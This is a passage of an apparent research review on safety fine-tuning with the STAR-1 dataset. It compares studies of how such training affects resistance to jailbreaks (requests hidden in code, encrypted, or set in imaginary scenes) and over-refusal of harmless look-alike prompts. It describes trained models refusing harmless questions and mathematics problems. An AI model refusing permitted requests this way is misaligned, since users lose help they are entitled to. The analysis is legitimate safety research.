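They also used AIR-Bench, which covers 314 specific risks taken from regulations and company policies. After training on STAR-1, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model refused 59% of the benchmark's requests, up from 26%, and Qwen3-8B refused 51%, up from 40%. The benchmark counts refusals, so some of the remaining responses may have been harmless. Still, these rates are far below the 93.3% safety rate that Wang and colleagues measured for the same distilled model, which suggests that a thousand examples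 leave many kinds of request uncovered.

Reinforcement learning on the same prompts worked better than fine-tuning. It raised the distilled model's AIR-Bench score to 66% and Qwen3-8B's to 58%, without reference traces or answers. STAR-1's prompts alone therefore don't explain why fine-tuning stopped improving the models. More fine-tuning data from elsewhere could even lower safety scores. SafeChain, for example, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

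#### Retests on Qwen3 and distilled models

The most extensive retest of STAR-1 is in *ThinkSafe*, where Lee and colleagues trained three distilled models and four Qwen3 models on the dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on two tests and the percentage of safe XSTest prompts refused, before and after training.

| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Safe prompts refused |
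|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 82.1 → 77.0 | 51.6 → 49.7 | 0.0 → 1.2 |
| Distilled 7B | 63.6 → 47.9 | 53.2 → 48.8 | 1.2 → 2.4 |
| Distilled 8B | 54.0 → 3.5 | 49.7 → 17.6 | 0.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66.5 → 38.0 | 52.8 → 50.6 | 5.2 → 22.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.1 → 7.7 | 51.1 → 46.6 | 1.2 → 10.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.3 → 5.8 | 43.0 → 35.2 | 0.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5 → 1.3 | 38.4 → 29.3 | 0.4 → 6.8 |

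The first row is the most surprising, because Wang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same thousand examples and reduced its rate of unsafe responses on StrongREJECT from 81.8% to 6.7%. Here the rate fell by only five percentage points. The main known difference is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains a small set of added weights, while Wang and colleagues updated every weight. LoRA worked well on the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, so whether a thousand examples are enough seems to depend on the combination of model and training method.

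Training on STAR-1 helped the Qwen3 models much more with StrongREJECT's direct questions than with WildJailbreak's disguised ones. Even the largest model gave harmful responses to 29.3% of the jailbreaks after this training. If these models can recognize that the requests are harmful, a thousand examples were not enough to make them respond safely and reliably.

Lee and colleagues' own method did far better on the larger Qwen3 models. They trained each target model on its own safe responses to SafeChain's prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of harmful responses fell to 0.3% on StrongREJECT and 7.4% on WildJailbreak, and the model refused only 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on SafeChain's original responses to the same prompts raised the StrongREJECT rate from 4.5% to 39.0%.

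ThinkSafe's advantage over STAR-1 could come from its much larger number of prompts, its harmless examples, or having the target model write the responses. Training Qwen3-8B on its own responses to STAR-1's thousand prompts would help separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

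## Whether small prompt sets teach surface cues of harm

STAR-1's thousand prompts are all harmful, so a model could fit them by learning to refuse alarming words instead of harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model may refuse the first question because it has learned what makes a request harmful, in this case that a person would get hurt, or because it has learned a surface cue, the word "shoot". Its answer to that question alone wouldn't show which it had learned.

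### The two predicted errors

The models behave differently once the cue and the harm come apart. Suppose a model refuses every prompt that contains "shoot" and answers all others:

| | Contains "shoot" | Doesn't contain "shoot" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How do I shoot someone?" Refuses, correctly | "How can I make sure my neighbor never wakes up?" Answers, wrongly |
| Harmless | "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Refuses, wrongly | "Where can I buy a camera?" Answers, correctly |

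A model that relied on a single surface cue would refuse harmless requests that contain the cue and answer harmful ones that lack it. Real models respond to many cues and also to meaning, so relying on cues should make both errors more likely, though not certain.

The training prompts determine which rules a model could learn. The next table compares three rules, with "shoot" as the only cue.

| Training prompts | Refuse harmful requests | Refuse the cue | Refuse everything |
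|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with the cue | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Those, plus harmful prompts without the cue | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Those with the cue, plus harmless prompts without it | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Those with the cue, plus harmless prompts that also have it | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

More varied harmful prompts can rule out a model's reliance on any single surface cue, but not its reliance on a long list of cues or a habit of refusing everything. This limits what a developer can achieve by selecting harmful prompts carefully.

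However, a model doesn't necessarily learn a rule just because it fits the data. The distilled models already seem to recognize many harmful requests, so they may learn to use that ability more easily than they learn a list of words, but only experiments can show which they do.

### Refusing what is left of a harmful prompt

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested for the first error by removing the harmful part of each training prompt. One prompt asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. GPT-4o rewrote it as a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. The team kept only the rewritten prompts that GPT-4o would answer. They had about 250 of these harmless prompts, which they call refusal triggers.

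The researchers used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that complied with most harmful requests. They fine-tuned it either only on harmful prompts paired with refusals or on a mix of these and general instructions, then gave it the remainders. GPT-4o also reworded each remainder in three ways, each further from the original than the last. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and general instructions |
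|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Same content in new words | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| One detail dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Several details dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The refusal-only results provide little evidence about whether models learn surface cues of harm. A model that refuses 96% of even the most heavily reworded prompts has probably learned to refuse nearly everything, since its training data contained only refusals.

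The last column is better evidence because the general instructions give the model many examples of harmless requests to answer, yet it still refused 71.37% of the remainders. Refusals fell by 26 points as the prompts lost more of their original content. Rewording the same content made almost no difference, so the model responded more to subjects and actions, such as retrieving documents from an office, than to exact wording. A surface cue can therefore be a whole harmless scenario that appeared in training only alongside a crime.

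Vaguer prompts may also look more innocent to any model. Before the team trained it, a Llama 2 chat model refused 22.18% of the remainders but only 3.21% of the most heavily reworded prompts. But the uncensored model's refusal rate before training was less than two points lower on the reworded prompts, so this effect can explain only a little of its 26-point drop after training.

Another of Xue and colleagues' results fits their explanation less well. After training on refusals and general instructions, the uncensored Llama model refused 95.75% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, up from none. An uncensored Qwen model refused 30.4%. Mathematics problems resemble a prompt about burglary much less than a question about a filing cabinet does, so similarity to the harmful prompts can't account for all these refusals. Some seem to occur because the model has become too ready to refuse in general.

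#### Evidence from hidden states

The team also looked for refusal triggers inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 only on refusals, adding a short agreeable opening to each one to teach the model to refuse even after it had started to comply. They then gave it ordinary questions from Koala, a collection of chat dialogues.

For each question, they compared the model's hidden state at the last token with the hidden states for the remainders, using cosine similarity averaged over all layers from the 15th onward. They then averaged the similarities for the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest remainders. The questions that the model refused were closer to the remainders than the questions it answered.

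Xue and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the remainders act as anchors for refusal. A simpler explanation is possible if the hidden states came from the fine-tuned model, as their description suggests. By the last token of a prompt, the later layers may already encode whether the model will refuse. The model refused about 95% of the remainders, so any other question it was about to refuse could look similar to them, whatever the reason for refusing it. Measuring similarity in the model before fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

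### Missing harm that the prompt doesn't state

The second error is harder to test because it is difficult to write a harmful prompt with no cues at all. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came close in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and compared texts that state the harmful aim outright with texts that imply it through scattered fragments, which a model has to combine to see the aim. A response counted as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest of five scores for fulfilling the aim.

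The team tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model before and after training on STAR-1. They also tested SafePATH, another safety-trained version of the same model. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe when the aim is stated | Safe when the aim is inferred | XSTest's safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
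| With SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |

Training on STAR-1 eliminated a model's unsafe responses to prompts that stated a harmful aim, but only about a third of its unsafe responses to prompts where the aim had to be inferred. The same model refused 91 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from four before training. A model that relied on surface cues would make both kinds of error.

Only over-refusal got worse after training, though. The model missed fewer inferred aims, so STAR-1 didn't cause that error, but it reduced it much less than unsafe responses to stated aims. Part of the reduction may come from a general increase in caution, since a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more requests whose harm it hasn't recognized.

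The failure may also have causes other than small prompt sets. Fu and colleagues tested 15 other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developers presumably used far more safety data than STAR-1 contains. With no unrelated text around the fragments, these models were safe 100% of the time on average when the aim was stated and 55% when it had to be inferred. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 had the same two scores. SafePATH's 82.3% shows that a small model can do much better, though with slightly more over-refusal.

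Some of the fragments contain cues that hint at harm. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to be the main problem, although the test requires an unusual kind of reading that could make any model less reliable. GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, worked out harmless aims presented in the same way at least 95% of the time, but its safety rate on the harmful ones ranged from 40% to 91%.

#### Requests hidden in code

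Some published jailbreaks hide the usual wording of a request by encoding it or placing it inside a computer program. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, tested STAR-1 against several of these. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on STAR-1 and another on 5,000 WildJailbreak examples and 1,000 general instructions. For the second set, the model wrote its own reasoning, guided by written safety rules. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

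| Test | Before training | STAR-1 | WildJailbreak and general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 60.4 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| CodeAttack (request placed in code) | 3.3 | 28.7 | 71.1 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted request) | 12.8 | 24.4 | 61.2 |
| DeepInception (imaginary scenes) | 13.1 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 31.3 | 73.3 | 89.1 |

Training on STAR-1 worked almost perfectly on plain requests and requests set in imaginary scenes, but it helped much less when requests were in code or encrypted. A model has to work out what an encrypted request says before it can give a harmful answer, and the model trained on STAR-1 did both in about three-quarters of the CodeChameleon tests. This is consistent with the second predicted error, though the model might instead have treated the prompt as a programming exercise and never considered whether the result was harmful.

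The last column shows that training on disguised requests can carry over to other kinds of disguise. The choice of prompts may not be the reason, because that training set was also six times the size of STAR-1, included general instructions and had traces in the model's own style. Wu and colleagues found the same gap between plain and disguised requests with Qwen3-14B. After training on STAR-1, the model responded safely to 99.6% of plain requests and an average of 62.5% across six kinds of jailbreak.

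### Does reasoning about the request help?

Defenders of policy-grounded data can reasonably argue that training on explanations should direct a model's attention to the meaning of a request. A model trained on bare refusals needs to learn only when to refuse, but a model trained on STAR-1 also has to explain what the user wants and which rule forbids it, which it can't do from the word "shoot" alone.

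Kim and Kim provide the best evidence for this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 general instructions, and changed only the answers to the harmful prompts. A typical answer begins with a stock refusal, such as an apology, followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. The table shows the share of prompts the model complied with, so a high figure is good for XSTest and bad for AdvBench.

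| Answer to each harmful prompt | XSTest's safe prompts | AdvBench's harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Stock refusal only | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Rationale, then stock refusal | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Removing the stock refusal raised compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 0.39 to 0.71, and naming the requested act in the rationale raised it to 0.80. Naming the act means writing, for example, that counterfeiting money is illegal, rather than only that this kind of behavior is illegal. Every row used the same prompts, so the difference came from the answers alone.

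This improvement came with little loss of safety. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 0.02 with stock refusals to 0.06 without them. Across four jailbreak tests, average compliance was 0.21 with stock refusals and 0.20 without. Three other models also refused fewer look-alikes when trained on rationales alone. Rationales cut to a single sentence worked about as well, so length doesn't explain the result.

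Kim and Kim also checked which words the models responded to by blanking out one word or part of a word at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. They inspected the results for 79 of XSTest's safe prompts. After training on stock refusals with rationales, the model responded mainly to a risky word in 60.8% of the prompts and to a meaningful part of the question in 8.8%. After training on rationales alone, it responded to a meaningful part in 98.7%. This is direct evidence that the form of the training answers can make a model rely on surface cues.

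#### What carries over to policy-grounded traces

STAR-1's records share two features with the better rows of the table. The trace usually restates the request and cites a specific rule, much like a rationale that names the act. The trace also comes before the refusal. Moving the refusal from the start to the end raised compliance with harmless look-alike prompts from 0.39 to 0.60.

The order of the trace and the answer matters because the opening words of an answer can decide the rest. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, a model without instruction training, on XSTest. When the researchers made its answers begin with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike, including a request to stop a Python process. In STAR-1, the model writes the trace first, so it can reason about the request before it apologizes.

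The answers in STAR-1 still contain stock refusals. Wang and colleagues wrote one, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request," into the harassment policy that the teacher model followed. The stock refusal made Kim and Kim's model somewhat less compliant wherever they put it.

Every prompt is harmful, so the traces also all reach the same kind of verdict. The trace for the example about threatening witnesses describes the user's intent as clear, which is true there and would be true of nearly every other STAR-1 prompt. A model could learn to identify the subject, cite the policy for that subject and declare the intent clear. Given "Where can I shoot a good photo?", it might cite the violence policy and refuse. Its trace would name a specific act and rule, but the refusal would still be based on a surface cue.

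Kim and Kim's experiment can't show whether this happens, because their training data included four harmless instructions for every harmful prompt, while STAR-1 has none. Their models also started without any training in following instructions or reasoning. When they told the trained models to think step by step, those trained on stock refusals still refused far more look-alikes than those trained on rationales alone. The instruction therefore wasn't enough to undo the effect of the training data, although a model trained to reason might have benefited more from it.

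#### When reasoning starts

Safety reasoning also helps only if the model does it. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning effort was safe on only 7% of the inferred aims. In 72.7% of the tests, it put the fragments together without recognizing the harm, and in 20.3% it gave a warning but complied anyway. At the highest effort, it was safe in 76% of the tests and failed to recognize the harm in 13.0%. More reasoning can therefore make up for a missing cue, at least in a model that already has extensive safety training.

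A model trained to reason about safety only on harmful prompts might learn to rely on surface cues to decide when to do so, and skip the reasoning when a jailbreak looks harmless. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised this concern in *RAPO* and included harmless prompts in their training data to prevent the problem.

The team's own results give little support to the worry that small prompt sets teach surface cues of harm. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on both harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 14.7% when the model was trained on harmful prompts alone. However, the harmful prompts included many complex jailbreaks, so the model practiced reasoning about disguised requests. It might have done worse if nearly all its training prompts had been undisguised.

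### STAR-1's gains on disguised requests

Wang and colleagues' results on WildJailbreak are the main evidence that STAR-1 teaches more than a reaction to alarming words. WildJailbreak's prompts are long and disguise the request with a story, a role or an excuse. Training on STAR-1 raised the safety rate on these prompts by 31.6 to 39.6 percentage points in all five distilled models. A model that reacted only to short, blunt questions would not have improved so much.

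The reasoning traces contributed to these gains. Without them, the safety rate on WildJailbreak fell by 21.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 21.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the models were only matching words, the traces should have mattered less.

But all 250 test prompts are harmful, so the test can't distinguish a model that recognizes disguised harm from one that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak. The disguise can itself serve as a cue, especially since STAR-1 also drew on WildJailbreak for training prompts. Gupta and colleagues found that chat models trained only on harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused more than three-quarters of the dataset's harmless look-alikes.

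Wang and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary chat models can easily score well without reasoning. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on STAR-1's prompts and answers with the reasoning traces removed, and it responded safely to 99.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 87.2% when the traces were included. The 99.6% was the highest score in the experiments, and it came from a model trained on plain answers that were mostly refusals. The model may have learned to recognize disguised harm, or to refuse nearly everything in the style of a jailbreak. The team could have settled the question by testing it on WildJailbreak's harmless half, but they didn't.

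Wei and colleagues trained three models on STAR-1 and also found large gains on WildJailbreak, but with more attacks still succeeding. They judged the reasoning as well as the answers, so a harmful trace counted as a successful attack even if the model then refused.

| Model | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | XSTest's safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.3% → 21.3% | 99.2% → 90.0% |
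| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.9% → 21.8% | 97.6% → 74.0% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 68.7% → 49.4% | 96.0% → 77.8% |

The largest model improved by 41 points on disguised attacks and lost only 9 on harmless look-alikes. Merely learning to refuse alarming words would not easily explain this result, because XSTest's safe prompts are full of them. The distilled model gained 19 points on attacks and lost 18 on look-alikes, which looks much more like a general increase in refusals. Models may therefore learn different things from the same thousand prompts, depending on how well they already recognize harm.

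### Narrow prompts, one-sided labels and uniform answers

Three features of a small harmful-only dataset could make a model rely on surface cues. The prompts may repeat a few words or subjects. The labels are one-sided if the model should refuse every prompt. Many answers may use the same apology. These features usually occur together, but they need different remedies.

One-sided labels have the clearest effect. When Xue and colleagues kept the harmful prompts and refusals the same but mixed in general harmless data, refusals of the remainders fell from 100% to 71.37%. In and colleagues likewise saw over-refusal rise sharply when they removed R1-ACT's 100 harmless prompts. Those prompts showed the model when to answer, which more varied harmful prompts would not have done. Harmless prompts that are closer to the harmful ones reduce refusals much further than general data does.

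Kim and Kim changed the answers while keeping the prompts and the share of harmful ones fixed, so uniform answers have a separate effect. Two more of their tests suggest that repetition is part of the problem. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", compliance with XSTest's safe prompts was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.39 with a stock refusal, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. When they used 15 differently worded refusals instead of stock ones, compliance rose to 0.55. A fixed opening, even one that isn't an apology, gives a model an easy response to attach to any cue.

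Developers who improve a dataset's reasoning traces but add no harmless prompts may see little reduction in over-refusal. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 both contain only harmful prompts. DirectRefusal repeats a single trace while STAR-1's traces vary, yet s1.1-7B scored almost the same on XSTest after training on either dataset.

Careful selection can change the narrowness of prompts more directly than any other feature, but the evidence on narrow prompts is the weakest. Kim and Kim came closest to isolating the effect of a single word. They trained five models, one each for the keywords "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each model, they used rationales throughout but added a stock refusal to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained its keyword. They then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts per keyword.

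The model trained with "shoot" as the keyword had a compliance rate of 0.72 on harmless "shoot" prompts, compared with 0.88 for the model trained on rationales alone. Compliance with "money" prompts fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when "money" was the keyword, but it also fell to 0.42 in each of the other four models, so only six points of the drop were specific to the word. Each of the five models complied with its own keyword's prompts 6 to 17 points less often than the other four did on average. With 50 prompts per keyword, six points is three prompts, so the smaller effects could be due to chance.

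So about fifty examples were enough to create a measurable cue, and a set of a thousand could easily contain that many prompts with the same word or subject. STAR-1's deduplication and balancing limit such repetition, but nobody has tested whether they reduce over-refusal. A direct test would be to train one model on a thousand harmful prompts about a few subjects and another on a thousand about many, with equally varied answers and the same harmless prompts in both sets. The nearest available comparison is between training on ten STAR-1 examples and training on all thousand. The full set caused less over-refusal, but it also involved many more training updates.

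## Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A model can't learn where refusal should stop from a dataset of only harmful prompts, because the dataset has no examples of requests to answer. Developers can add benign counterparts, which are harmless prompts that keep much of a harmful prompt's wording or structure but change the intent. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, calls such pairing the established method for testing over-refusal. Several teams now also use it for training.

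### How close a counterpart has to be

A toy calculation shows why the resemblance matters. Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever the sum *b* + *a* + *s* + *h* is above zero. Here *b* is the model's general tendency to refuse. The sum includes *a* only if the prompt contains alarming words, *s* only if its scenario is common in harmful prompts, and *h* only if its intent is harmful. Training has to find values that fit every example.

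| Training prompts | New condition | Could alarming words alone decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | *b* + *a* + *s* + *h* > 0 | Yes |
| Those, plus general harmless prompts | *b* < 0 | Yes |
| Those, plus harmless prompts with the same scenario | *b* + *s* < 0 | Yes |
| Those, plus harmless prompts with the same scenario and alarming words | *b* + *a* + *s* < 0 | No |

*h* has to be positive only in the last row, because nothing else there can raise the sum from below zero to above it. Real models don't add up four numbers, but the same logic applies to them. The only cues a harmless counterpart can train a model not to rely on are those it shares with the harmful prompt.

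### STAR-1's 915 harmless prompts

After seeing signs of over-refusal on XSTest, Wang and colleagues built a harmless set as a preliminary fix. GPT-4o rewrote each of STAR-1's 1,000 prompts into a "completely harmless" request with similar structure or wording, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each rewrite. GPT-4o then scored each record from 1 to 5 for safety, reasoning quality and willingness to answer, and the team kept the 915 that scored 5 on all three.

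In the published pair, the harmful prompt is a request for help emailing a bad link to a "nasty boss" so that a virus will destroy his computer. The harmless rewrite is a question about how to email him a link to computer security tips. The teacher's trace contains a long plan for the email, and the answer is a polite draft with a subject line. The trace includes two mentions of an "example response" that isn't in the prompt, but GPT-4o still gave the reasoning full marks.

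Adding the harmless records changed the average results of two models as follows.

| Measure | STAR-1 alone | With harmless records |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal score on XSTest | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Safety rate | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 56.3% | 57.2% |

The starting averages match those of the distilled 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so the team probably used these two. Adding the harmless records cut over-refusal by about 30%, but unsafe responses rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, an increase of more than half. If harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were equally common, the models would make about two and a half fewer wrongful refusals for each extra unsafe response. That would be a good trade for a homework helper but perhaps a bad one for a model that answers chemistry questions from the public.

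#### Boundary cases or plainly innocent requests

Most of the rewrites seem to be innocent requests rather than hard cases. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o that a rewrite must not "appear suspicious", which excludes the prompts a cautious model is most likely to refuse. Of the five sample rewrites in their instructions, one keeps the alarming verb but changes the target from a house to a locked Excel spreadsheet that the user wants to break into. The other four drop the words "bomb", "spy", "poison" and "hack".

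The published pair has the same weakness. Its harmless prompt keeps the boss, the email and the link but drops "nasty", "virus" and "destroy", so the pair belongs in the third row of the toy calculation. A model could learn from it that emailing a boss is fine and still refuse every prompt that mentions a virus.

The filter probably made the set even easier. If the teacher gave a hesitant answer to a harmless rewrite because it looked dangerous, the record scored lower on willingness to answer, and the team dropped it. Some of the 85 rejected records may have been the most useful. STAR-1's harmful half also leaves out borderline requests, so neither half has many borderline examples.

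The published example of a trace for a harmless prompt contains no check of whether the request is safe and cites no policy, while STAR-1's traces for harmful prompts turn to the policy almost immediately. If this difference is typical, training on both kinds of trace could also teach a model to classify a prompt as harmful or harmless before it starts reasoning, when it chooses which kind of trace to write.

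Still, the XSTest score rose by 9.2 points, although many of XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words. Plainly innocent rewrites may teach a model more than the toy calculation suggests, or adding harmless prompts of any kind may make it less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues tried adding 100, 500 and all 915 rewrites, but they didn't try adding 915 ordinary questions, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

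### Matched prompts against general ones

Xue and colleagues made that comparison with a different dataset. They fine-tuned their uncensored Llama 3 model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and added either about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, or 248 matched prompts. The matched prompts were the harmless parts left over from the harmful training prompts. The table shows percentages.

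| Test | Before training | 22,000 general prompts | 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala's chat questions refused | 5.00 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench's harmless requests refused | 10.00 | 96.00 | 56.00 |
| GSM8K's mathematics problems refused | 0.00 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| OR-Bench's hard look-alikes refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
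| Successful attacks, HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

(OR-Bench is a large set of harmless prompts that look toxic, and SORRY-Bench has 450 unsafe requests on 45 topics.)

The matched set, with about 1% as many harmless prompts, cut refusals of Koala's questions by nearly two-thirds. But successful attacks on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, so some of the additional successes may have been harmless answers.

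Every refusal rate in Xue and colleagues' table is higher after training than before, although they write that their method brings refusals below the level before training. The model still refused more than half of the hard look-alikes. An uncensored Qwen model also refused less on Koala with matched prompts (15%) than with general ones (43.33%), but it still refused 75% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

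For anyone building a dataset, the most useful result is that nearly all the benefit of the matched prompts depended on keeping the whole scenario. When the team dropped one detail from each matched prompt, the Llama model refused 54.56% of Koala's questions, almost as many as with the general instructions. When the team dropped several details, it refused 60.34%. Successful attacks on SORRY-Bench fell to 3.46% and 4.23%, respectively. However, the team reports only one result for each version.

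The balance between refusing harmless requests and resisting attacks also depended on the training method. Under reinforcement learning, matched prompts reduced refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

### Varying the share of harmless prompts

In the reinforcement learning stage of TARS, Kim and colleagues kept the total at 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share, testing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. The other half resembled harmful ones and came from the easier part of OR-Bench, whose builders had language models write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones.

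The two kinds of prompt earn rewards in different ways. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation tool gives the answer a harm score in each of several categories, and the safety reward is

*r* = 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 − the highest score otherwise.

A refusal, an irrelevant remark and a blank answer can therefore all get the maximum score. For a harmless prompt, a separate reward model scores how well the answer does what the user asked, so a refusal gets a low score.

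When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising and the responses became much shorter. The resulting model declined to answer "How do I shoot a goal in football?" because it reasoned that it shouldn't explain how to injure another player. If the earlier fine-tuning data included empty traces, the model skipped the reasoning and gave a one-line apology. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts answered the same question in detail.

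As the share of harmful prompts rose from 10% to 90%, the model resisted more attacks, but it also refused more of XSTest's safe prompts and produced shorter reasoning. Including harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones reduced refusals without making the model less safe. This improvement was visible when harmful prompts made up at least half of the mix.

When Kim and colleagues used the same five mixtures for supervised fine-tuning, which is how developers use STAR-1, the share of harmless prompts had little effect on safety. This is consistent with the STAR-1 result, because even the mixture with the largest share of harmful prompts had 200 harmless ones, while STAR-1 has none. R1-ACT's 100 harmless prompts also made a large difference. In fine-tuning, including some harmless prompts may matter much more than their exact proportion.

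### Separating look-alikes inside the model

Harmless prompts can also help without answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) adds a stage before safety training in which the model learns only to represent harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes differently.

Their argument starts from how training on one prompt affects another. If a model trains on a refusal to prompt *x*, its tendency to refuse another prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to

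*K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*z*(*x*′) ∇*z*(*x*)ᵀ,

where *z* is the list of scores the model gives to possible next words and ∇*z* is how those scores respond to changes in the model's weights. If both prompts depend on the weights in similar ways, *K* is large and the refusal spreads. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, the team found that *K* between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training.

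The additional stage, contrastive refinement, uses 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 safe ones. A loss function at a middle layer pulls together the hidden states of prompts in the same group and pushes the two groups apart, most strongly for pairs that are still similar. The later layers stay frozen. The team then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 other harmful prompts with safe responses.

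The table compares this with the same fine-tuning alone, and with fine-tuning that includes XSTest's safe prompts as ordinary examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench answered | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Fine-tuning | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen 1.5B | With look-alikes added | 75 | 69 | 77 |
| Qwen 1.5B | With refinement first | 98 | 83 | 81 |
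| Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning | 66 | 34 | 95 |
| Qwen 7B | With look-alikes added | 74 | 53 | 95 |
| Qwen 7B | With refinement first | 93 | 71 | 94 |
| Llama 8B | Fine-tuning | 79 | 59 | 93 |
| Llama 8B | With look-alikes added | 84 | 59 | 91 |
| Llama 8B | With refinement first | 93 | 85 | 91 |

The XSTest scores are weak evidence of how the models handle new prompts, because the models trained on the XSTest prompts. OR-Bench is the fairer test, and on it refinement beat adding look-alike prompts by 14 to 26 points with almost no loss of safety. But answer quality fell somewhat, with a judge model preferring the refined 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models' answers to those of models with plain fine-tuning only about 46% of the time.

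Adding look-alikes directly may have done poorly here because there were so few. The 250 prompts made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data and weren't matched to its harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues used about the same number, but matched them to the harmful prompts and left out the general instructions.

The experiment also suggests that Xue and colleagues' results with general data may not be typical. Both teams mixed harmful prompts with about 20,000 Alpaca instructions, but Lu and colleagues' Llama model answered 59% of OR-Bench's harmless look-alikes, while Xue and colleagues' model answered almost none. The models and training settings differed, so part of the advantage of matched prompts may come from comparing them with an unusually poor general-data result.

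*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method from October that separates harmful and harmless prompts at the model's last layer. The method also prevents updates based on wrongly refused prompts from following the main directions associated with refusal.

### A boundary inside one topic

STAR-1's categories define harm mostly by subject, but a developer may want a model to refuse some requests about a subject and answer others. *Safety for Whom?*, from September 2026, tests this distinction in politics. The model should refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same events.

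Training only on political refusals made Qwen3-8B refuse far too many safe prompts. Its refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, a problem the safety tests alone would not have revealed.

The team then generated pairs of harmless and harmful prompts about the same political subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. The target was 40% clear cases, 40% borderline cases and a mixture for the remaining 20%, so this set includes the borderline prompts that STAR-1 avoids.

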